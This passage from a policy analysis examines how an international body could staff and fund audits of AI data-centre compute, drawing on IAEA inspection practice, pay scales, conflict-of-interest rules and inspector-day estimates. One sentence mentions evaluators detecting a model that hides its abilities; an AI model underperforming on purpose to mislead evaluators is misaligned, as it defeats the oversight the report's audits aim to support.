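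OpenAI was further behind. In October, according to CNBC, it said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details within weeks. It had just dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this.

Independence is difficult at both companies because each chooses its own evaluators. Anthropic is paying directly for work by Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. IAEA inspectors, by contrast, may not take instructions from any authority outside the agency.

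Even METR's access would not be enough to audit compute, because it excludes customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic generally tries to share architecture when the stakes justify it, after an internal review, but worries about leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors. The compute balance described earlier starts from a model's parameter count, which is normally part of its architecture. Without that number, an evaluator would have to rely on the company's own figure for how many operations a training run needed. Without customer data, the evaluator would also struggle to check that chips the company says are serving customers really are.

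*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and colleagues, proposes a more demanding approach called AI Assurance Levels, a scale for how much confidence an audit of a developer's safety and security practices can provide. Brundage and colleagues say the highest level, which includes short-notice inspections, is not yet feasible. The IAEA routinely makes short-notice visits, so its experience would be most valuable at that level. The scale is for companies' practices, though, so an auditor could give a developer a high grade without counting its chips.

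### Which tasks could a nuclear inspector do?

The table groups the main tasks under the three example rules by who could do them. This grouping is an inference from the job descriptions and the state of the instruments. There is no published trial of retraining nuclear inspectors for data centres, so "weeks" is an estimate.

| Rule | Task | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Compare the chip register with delivery, sales and scrap records | Inspector after weeks of training |
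| Location | Choose chips at random, read serial numbers and request signatures | Inspector after weeks of training |
| Location | Decide whether a suspicious chip or circuit board is genuine | Hardware engineer |
| Shutdown | Check seals and cameras on idle racks | Inspector, almost at once |
| Shutdown | Establish that the meters cover every power supply | Data-centre electrical engineer |
| Shutdown | Read the meters and question any rise | Inspector after weeks of training |
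| Use | Find mismatches between declared workloads and job records | Inspector after weeks of training |
| Use | Estimate how efficiently the chips ran | Machine-learning engineer with experience of large clusters |
| Use | Install network taps and check them for tampering | Network or hardware engineer |
| Use | Re-run segments of a declared workload | Trained technician |
| Use | Explain why a re-run failed | Machine-learning researcher |
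| Use | Look for a hidden purpose in code or training data | Machine-learning researcher |
| Use | Interview the operator's engineers | Inspector and machine-learning researcher together |

Under the location rule, inspectors could do most of the work. Three of them could check the sample of 300 chips in just over two days. If 1% of the chips failed to produce a valid signature, a hardware engineer would need to examine three chips. At two hours each, that would take six hours, about a tenth of the total working time.

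The shutdown rule requires an engineer mainly at the beginning, to trace the cables, find the generators and decide where the meters go. After that, most visits would consist of checking seals, reviewing footage and reading instruments, which inspectors already do at nuclear sites.

The use rule is different because the inspector could find a mismatch but usually couldn't explain it. Suppose job records show that a declared training run took 20% more chip-hours than planned, and the operator says engineers restarted it twice after hardware faults. An inspector could ask for the fault logs and check the dates, but only someone who has run large training jobs could judge whether two restarts would waste that many chip-hours.

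How many such people an auditing body needs depends heavily on how often honest work fails its checks. Re-running 93 segments per site each quarter, as in the earlier example, would mean 1,116 segments at 12 sites like ours. Suppose each failure takes two researchers a week to investigate, and a researcher works 60 days a quarter:

| Share of honest segments that fail | Failures per quarter | Researchers needed full-time |
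|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | Fewer than 1 |
| 1% | 11 | About 2 |
| 10% | 112 | About 19 |

Better software for reproducing results would therefore ease the shortage of experts more than recruiting could. The figures exclude time spent examining code and data, which might well take longer than the failed re-runs.

### Instruments that need less expertise

The division of tasks could change as instruments improve, as it did in nuclear safeguards. Analysing nuclear material used to require sending a sample to a laboratory. In 1966 the physicist Bob Keepin started a programme at Los Alamos to develop instruments that inspectors could use on site. By 1971 the laboratory had designed a battery-powered detector the size of a briefcase, which the IAEA used for many years. Inspectors still needed to understand what they were measuring, but a short course could teach them to use the equipment.

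Belfield describes a proposal that would do something similar for chips. The auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about what it is computing. An inspector could learn to operate such a system in a few days, provided engineers had already worked out how long an idle chip should take to answer and what else might delay it. Belfield also expects inspectors to check chips for tampering and to compare what they find with the site's usage reports.

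Ansari cites a proposal for cloud providers to use their records to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reaches set fractions of a regulatory threshold, without seeing the customer's code or data. An inspector used to comparing a plant's records with a state's reports could audit those warnings. It would be harder to find a customer who had split the work among several providers.

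### Training people from the AI side

The IAEA's courses could also train people who already know AI. A machine-learning researcher could probably learn to draw a sample, check a seal and write an inspection report within a few months, since the IAEA teaches these skills to physicists in about that time. A nuclear inspector would need years to become a machine-learning researcher. So for the use rule, it makes more sense to train AI specialists as inspectors than to train nuclear inspectors in AI. This is less clear for the location and shutdown rules, where a retrained inspector could start sooner.

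METR's staff would have to learn a lot about hardware too. Someone who can tell that a model is hiding its abilities may not know whether a network tap is on the right cable. Most of the people who do know run data centres, so many of them work for the companies that auditors would be checking.

Los Alamos offers a useful model for teaching all of these groups. An AI equivalent would have racks of real servers containing dummy chips, copied serial numbers, bypassed taps and a few innocent faults. Trainees would have to identify each one, as inspectors do with the mystery container. Rivals might even be able to share the facility. Los Alamos has trained people from more than 50 countries and created a course for China's nuclear authorities.

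The course would need frequent revision. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, contrast the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspection procedures from 1997 largely still hold, with AI, whose capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. At the fast end of that range, capabilities would have changed by the time a recruit finished a six-month course. The IAEA's method of designing training would help. Its staff first identify what a task requires, then build a course around it and evaluate the results, so they can replace one part without rewriting the rest.

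### Mixed teams

No single profession has all the expertise in the table, so an auditing body would have to combine several, as the IAEA already does. Inspectors collect samples and records, technicians maintain the cameras and seals, chemists analyse the samples, and statisticians and other analysts evaluate the results. The state evaluation group brings the evidence together. The pair counting fuel in a pond also divide the work, with one looking and the other checking the list.

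An AI auditing body could copy this arrangement. Inspectors would visit the site, control the seals and keep the record. A hardware engineer would join them for the first visit and whenever a chip failed a test. Machine-learning researchers could stay at the trusted cluster or at headquarters until a re-run failed, which would also limit how many people saw the operator's most sensitive information. Inspectors might miss something a researcher would have noticed, so researchers should also go on some ordinary visits.

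Inspectors' nationality matters as much as their profession. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. Bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time, while multilateral treaties used an international organisation's inspectors 47.4% of the time. An agreement between only the United States and China would therefore probably start with American auditors in China and Chinese auditors in America. These figures don't measure how well each kind of inspector did the job.

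The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is the best-known example of such an exchange. For 13 years, 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and watched every truck that left to make sure none carried a banned missile. Their Soviet counterparts did the same at a plant in Utah. Auditors living beside a data centre could similarly watch for departing chips, and could reach an idle hall within minutes of an alarm. Watching the gate would not help them check compliance with the use rule, which would require engineers and researchers on the resident team to work inside.

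Andersson Sundén and colleagues oppose giving the IAEA extra duties for AI. For a multilateral treaty, they propose a new organisation that would rely mainly on continuous monitoring. Its inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely and make other visits when the data look wrong or a state asks. They also want anomalies in compute to trigger some inspections automatically, because states have often been unwilling to accuse a violator with a powerful ally. Engineers and machine-learning researchers would have to set those triggers, since an inspector sent to a data centre on a false alarm could not tell that the threshold was wrong.

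## Recruitment, pay and the IAEA's spare capacity

A mixed team of inspectors, engineers and researchers would be hard to hire. Machine-learning researchers can earn several times an inspector's salary at the companies they would be auditing, and the IAEA's experienced inspectors already have more nuclear work than the agency's budget comfortably covers.

### Who inspected under past treaties

The fullest data on how treaties have staffed their inspections come from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. Andersson Sundén and colleagues published their analysis as a blog post after a two-day research sprint with about 60 participants in April 2026. It covers treaties from 1959 to 2015 and distinguishes between states that inspect each other, organisations that a treaty creates to do the inspections, and existing organisations that take on the job.

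Bilateral treaties used an organisation's inspectors 4.9% of the time, compared with 47.4% for multilateral ones. According to the post, two states can manage mutual inspections, but hundreds of them would be hard to coordinate. A neutral organisation's findings are also harder to dismiss as political. The post gives percentages without counts, so the tenfold difference may depend on very few cases. If 4.9% means 2 cases out of 41, for example, one more case would reduce the ratio to about 6.5.

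Organisations also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other did. The post's examples are the IAEA's cameras and seals and the 337 facilities of the network that detects nuclear tests. The difference may show only that a permanent body can afford to maintain such equipment. Remote monitoring still matters for staffing, because each reliable instrument saves some visits.

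States also monitor each other with their own satellites and signals intelligence. The ten clauses that forbade interference with this monitoring and the seven that banned concealment were all in bilateral treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would like a multilateral AI treaty to protect such monitoring, which would be new for a treaty of that kind. The monitoring would give inspectors leads without requiring more inspectors, but smaller states would have to rely on what larger states chose to share.

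### The pay gap

Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) at $80,000 to $130,000 a year. They say senior machine-learning engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million, which would be between nearly 4 and about 38 times as much. The post gives no source for either range.

The inspectors' range fits the UN salary scale, which the IAEA uses. On the January 2023 scale, net base pay started at about $64,000 for grade P-3, the grade of the inspector vacancy described earlier, and about $77,000 for P-4. Staff also receive a supplement that depends on the cost of living where they work. A 40% supplement would bring starting pay to about $90,000 and $108,000.

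Most UN staff pay no income tax on their salaries, so the gap in take-home pay is smaller than the gap in salaries. An engineer who paid 30% in tax would need to earn about $186,000 to take home $130,000. The bottom of the engineers' range is 2.7 times that $186,000.

The engineers' range is harder to confirm. In 2025, leading American laboratories commonly advertised base salaries of roughly $300,000 to $500,000 for research engineers, plus shares. A total of $500,000 is therefore believable for a senior engineer, but probably only a small minority earn $3 million. The UK AI Security Institute has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000, which after British tax is not much more than a P-4 inspector earns. It has still hired researchers from leading laboratories, so some people will accept a large pay cut to do this work.

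An auditing body might also need fewer of these specialists than the comparison suggests. By the earlier estimate, explaining failed re-runs at 12 sites would take about 19 researchers, even if 10% of honest segments failed. Paying 20 specialists $500,000 a year each instead of $130,000 would cost an extra $7.4 million a year, which governments could afford if they wanted a treaty badly enough. The more likely obstacles are the salary scale, which has no grade for such specialists, and resentment among inspectors who would earn about a quarter as much for the same trip.

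### Contracts, nationality and empty posts

The OPCW limits its staff to seven years, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues say already drives experienced people out. The IAEA also hires professionals on fixed terms, usually for three years at first, and has long treated seven years as the normal maximum. It can make exceptions, and some inspectors stay much longer.

Under a strict seven-year limit, a body with 300 auditors would lose about 43 each year even if nobody resigned early. If each replacement took nine months to hire and six months to train, and the body began looking only when somebody left, about 54 of the 300 posts would be empty or occupied by trainees at any time. But fixed terms make departures predictable, so the body could recruit replacements early if its budget covered both salaries during the overlap.

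The seven-year limit makes more sense for machine-learning researchers than for inspectors. Inspectors get better at following up discrepancies over decades, so losing them after seven years is a waste. A researcher who left a laboratory seven years ago, however, might no longer recognise how engineers train models. An AI body would do better with terms of two or three years for researchers and long contracts for inspectors than with one rule for everyone.

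Nationality would narrow the choice further. Under the IAEA's Statute, competence comes first in hiring, but the Agency should also recruit widely across the world and consider how much each member contributes. The United States and China together pay 45% of the regular budget, according to an opinion article in The Korea Times, *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026). Similar rules at an AI body would favour citizens of these two countries, which have the most relevant experience, but each country would be most likely to refuse the other's citizens as auditors.

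### Auditors with ties to the companies

Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors have relatively few lucrative jobs in private industry to return to. AI auditors would have many, often with the companies they had just inspected. An auditor who hoped to join a developer might hesitate to accuse it of hiding a training run.

Recruits who own shares in a developer have a conflict of interest from the first day. Suppose a researcher leaves a developer with $2 million of its shares and joins the auditing body for $130,000 a year. If a critical report reduced the share price by 10%, the researcher would lose $200,000, more than a year's pay. The body could require recruits to sell their shares, but shares in a private company can be hard to sell quickly. Until the shares are sold, the body should not assign the researcher to audit that company or its close competitors, since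 bad news about a rival could raise the value of the shares.

Barring auditors from inspecting their former employers would be workable if recruits came from several companies. If they came equally from five developers with equal numbers of sites, each auditor could still inspect four fifths of the sites. If most came from one developer, audits of its sites would be the hardest to staff.

Departing auditors need a waiting period before they join a company they have inspected. Paying ten leavers $130,000 each for a one-year wait would cost $1.3 million, and many candidates would probably refuse the restriction without that pay. The wait would delay the reward for pleasing a future employer but would not remove the temptation. Pairing a former industry engineer with a career inspector, and having both sign the findings, would make it harder for one person to overlook a violation.

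Governments can also compromise the people they lend. The IAEA relies on "cost-free experts", whom member states provide at their own expense. These experts must not take instructions from their governments while they serve, but most expect to return home afterwards. The same arrangement would quickly give an AI body American and Chinese specialists, but there would be some doubt about their loyalty.

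### Does the IAEA have people to spare?

*Safeguarding a Nuclear Energy "Boom"* (Findlay, 2025), a paper for NTI, puts the regular safeguards budget at €167.7 million a year for 2024 and 2025. That is 39% of the Agency's regular budget, which implies a total of about €430 million, a better estimate than the €370 million inferred earlier from unpaid contributions. Member states hold the budget to zero real growth, meaning that it rises only with inflation. Between 2019 and 2023, however, safeguards funding rose 12.5% while prices in the euro area rose 17.6%, a cut of about 4% in what the money could buy.

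Meanwhile, inspections rose from 1,962 in 2012 to 2,324 in 2023, and complementary accesses from 57 to 136. The Department spent its entire safeguards budget in 2023. Findlay reports that the Agency increasingly has to freeze regular posts, and that it can't fill those posts with cost-free experts or pay for them with donations.

He also lists safeguards activities that the 2025 regular budget funded only partly or not at all, including €10.3 million for instruments and €3.2 million for training. Without the items for Iran, North Korea and the nuclear-weapon states, the list totals about €34.8 million, or a fifth of the regular safeguards budget. Governments usually cover such gaps with voluntary contributions, but the Agency can't count on that money when it plans.

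The Agency's finances worsened in 2026. In June it had only enough cash to operate until mid-August, according to the EU's statement on its finances, *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency*. More than half the members had not paid. The budget would now not rise even with inflation, and the Agency was looking for savings, including in staff benefits. The Korea Times names the United States and China among the late payers. It also reports that the IAEA has 800 inspectors, but that figure probably includes other safeguards staff, since only about 280 inspectors went into the field in 2021.

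New reactors will add to the workload more slowly than talk of a nuclear boom suggests. Findlay expects about 20 more large reactors under safeguards by the early 2030s, plus seven in India. If all 27 each needed the maximum of 50 person-days of routine inspection a year, the total would be 1,350 person-days, or about 9% of the time inspectors spent in the field in 2021. China is building more reactors than any other country, but as a nuclear-weapon state it does not have to place them under safeguards.

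Small modular reactors, which companies hope to mass-produce in factories, are less predictable. Some designs would sit in remote places or on barges, and others would use liquid fuel or pebbles that move through the reactor, so inspectors couldn't simply count fuel assemblies. Findlay doubts that many will operate before the 2030s, but the Agency must develop methods for them now. It must also design safeguards for permanent waste stores and keep checking closed reactors until operators remove the fuel. *AIEA estima que capacidade de energia nuclear pode mais que triplicar* (2026) reports an IAEA estimate that nuclear capacity could more than triple by 2060, partly because of AI's demand for electricity. Data centres could therefore add to the inspectors' nuclear work before anyone asks them to audit AI compute.

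The Agency's Iran specialists may have spare time. Before the 2025 war, monitoring under the 2015 nuclear deal cost €17.1 million a year, of which €12.6 million came from the regular budget. By September 2026 the Agency had carried out only one inspection in Iran in more than six months, according to the Turkish newspaper report *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı* (Dünya). But these specialists are also the hardest staff for the Agency to lend, because they would have to find and measure the missing uranium if Iran reopened its plants. Findlay expects any new agreement to increase the work significantly.

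### Inspector-days for 12 large data centres

No published count shows how many inspector-days AI audits would take, so this estimate uses 12 sites like the example with 100,000 chips. It counts days of up to eight hours on site and leaves out travel, time at headquarters and the search for undeclared sites. The assumptions for each site are:

- **Location rule:** two people visit for two days each month, and four people carry out a larger count for five days once a year. That makes 68 person-days.
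- **Shutdown rule with remote monitoring:** two people visit for one day a week, or 104 person-days a year.
- **Shutdown rule with resident inspectors:** one inspector is on duty at all hours, in three shifts. That makes 1,095 person-days.
- **Use rule:** the location visits take 68 person-days, watching repairs takes 540 (the earlier middle estimate), two people running the trusted cluster on 250 working days take 500, and investigating failed re-runs takes 37. The total is 1,145.

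The staff column assumes that travelling inspectors spend 52 days a year in the field, as the IAEA's did in 2021, and that resident staff work 220 days:

| Arrangement | Person-days at 12 sites | Share of IAEA field days in 2021 | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location rule | 816 | 6% | 16 |
| Shutdown rule, remote monitoring | 1,248 | 9% | 24 |
| Shutdown rule, resident inspectors | 13,140 | 90% | 60 |
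| Use rule | 13,740 | 94% | 63 |

The IAEA might be able to provide 16 inspectors for the location rule if somebody paid for their replacements. The use rule would take almost as many days in the field as all the IAEA's nuclear inspections, and many of those days would need engineers the agency doesn't employ. Watching repairs would take the most time. Sealing only the monitoring devices would remove most of those 540 days, but it would give the weaker protection described earlier.

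Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to the chips until secure on-chip mechanisms are ready. The body would therefore probably need its largest staff in its early years, when it had the least experience of hiring and training inspectors.

Twelve sites may also be too few, since Epoch AI's database listed 86 in September 2026. Many of these are not the size of the example site, but if they all were, the location rule would require about 5,800 person-days a year and the use rule about 98,000, which is nearly seven times the IAEA's field days.

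### Assigning inspectors to AI work

Governments could add AI to the IAEA's duties and have its inspectors visit data centres. The NPT similarly gave verification to an existing agency. This would save time because the inspectors already have employment contracts, legal protections and experience with hostile hosts. They could start with seals and chip counts while others built the instruments for the use rule.

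Few of those who want an "IAEA for AI" want the IAEA itself to do the auditing, however. Belfield proposes a new International AI Agency on the IAEA's model, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues say outright that they don't want the IAEA to take on AI. The IAEA's finances support their position. Findlay explains that developing countries expect any increase in safeguards spending to come with a roughly proportionate increase in technical assistance, so inspecting data centres could cost members about twice the price of the inspections themselves. The first inspections would also be in the United States and China, where the IAEA's regular budget doesn't fund even nuclear safeguards.

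### Lending individual inspectors

Secondment would be a smaller commitment. An inspector would work for an AI body for a year or two and then return to the IAEA, which would keep the job open. Five such inspectors could write the inspection procedures, train the first recruits and lead the early visits. The IAEA already borrows staff from member states. It counts these cost-free experts and junior professionals among the most valuable help it receives, partly because they train the next generation of safeguards staff.

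The objection is that an AI body would want the IAEA's best people, and the IAEA would lose them during a cash crisis. Governments could reimburse the salaries, but the IAEA couldn't immediately replace someone with 20 years of experience. Former inspectors would be a better source. If the IAEA's 280 or so inspectors all left at the seven-year limit, about 40 would become available each year. Exceptions to the limit reduce that number, but an AI body could still fill several posts a year with former inspectors without taking anyone from nuclear work.

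### Borrowing the training and the laboratories

Another possibility is to copy the IAEA's support network instead of recruiting its inspectors. Findlay counts 23 countries with support programmes, including the United States, China and Russia, plus a European Union programme. They provide experts, equipment, research and places to train, mostly in kind. The Department directs this help through a published 230-page document that describes 27 development plans and what each one needs.

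An AI body could publish a similar list long before it had inspectors, beginning with network taps, tamper-evident enclosures and reference training runs. National laboratories could start work on these without a treaty. Findlay wants more countries to create such programmes, but he warns that the Agency has come to depend on voluntary help for essential work, and he calls this arrangement precarious.

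An added difficulty for AI is that the countries with the best laboratories would also be the main ones under inspection, so each would suspect the other's instruments. Joint design and the random dismantling described earlier would help, but would slow the work. This approach also produces instruments and courses but no inspectors, so it can only prepare for one of the other approaches.

### Founding a separate inspectorate

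Most of the detailed proposals favour a new organisation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would model it on the OPCW, which has about 100 inspectors and works closely with industry. Its remote monitoring would use data on power grids, chip exports and cloud services, plus readings that companies volunteer. Scher and colleagues want a body under a council led by the United States and China. Belfield would let one grow out of the existing network of government AI institutes, which would first test models together, then agree on safeguards, and finally try out data centre audits.

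A new body could set its own salaries, give researchers short contracts and inspectors long ones, and write conflict-of-interest rules for an industry that pays in shares. The main drawback is time. Belfield acknowledges that building such institutions may take years or decades, while the IAEA could send inspectors after a few weeks' training.

Funding is the other drawback, because a new body that relied on members' dues would face the IAEA's current problems. The UN began 2026 with no cash reserves and record arrears of about $1.57 billion on its regular budget, according to Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls*. Stricker (2026) notes in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* that the US government was reportedly limiting money for two leading nonproliferation agencies, even though the State Department had said they directly advance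 American security.

A charge on operators would be more dependable. The IAEA's regular safeguards budget, which also covers laboratories and headquarters, works out at roughly €12,000 for each day an inspector spends in the field. At that rate, checking the use rule at 12 sites would cost about €165 million, or $184 million, a year. The 1.2 million chips at those sites would cost about $37.5 billion at H100 prices, so an annual charge of 0.5% of the purchase price would cover the inspections. Operators should pay it into a common fund, so that no company could threaten to withhold the salaries of the people inspecting it.
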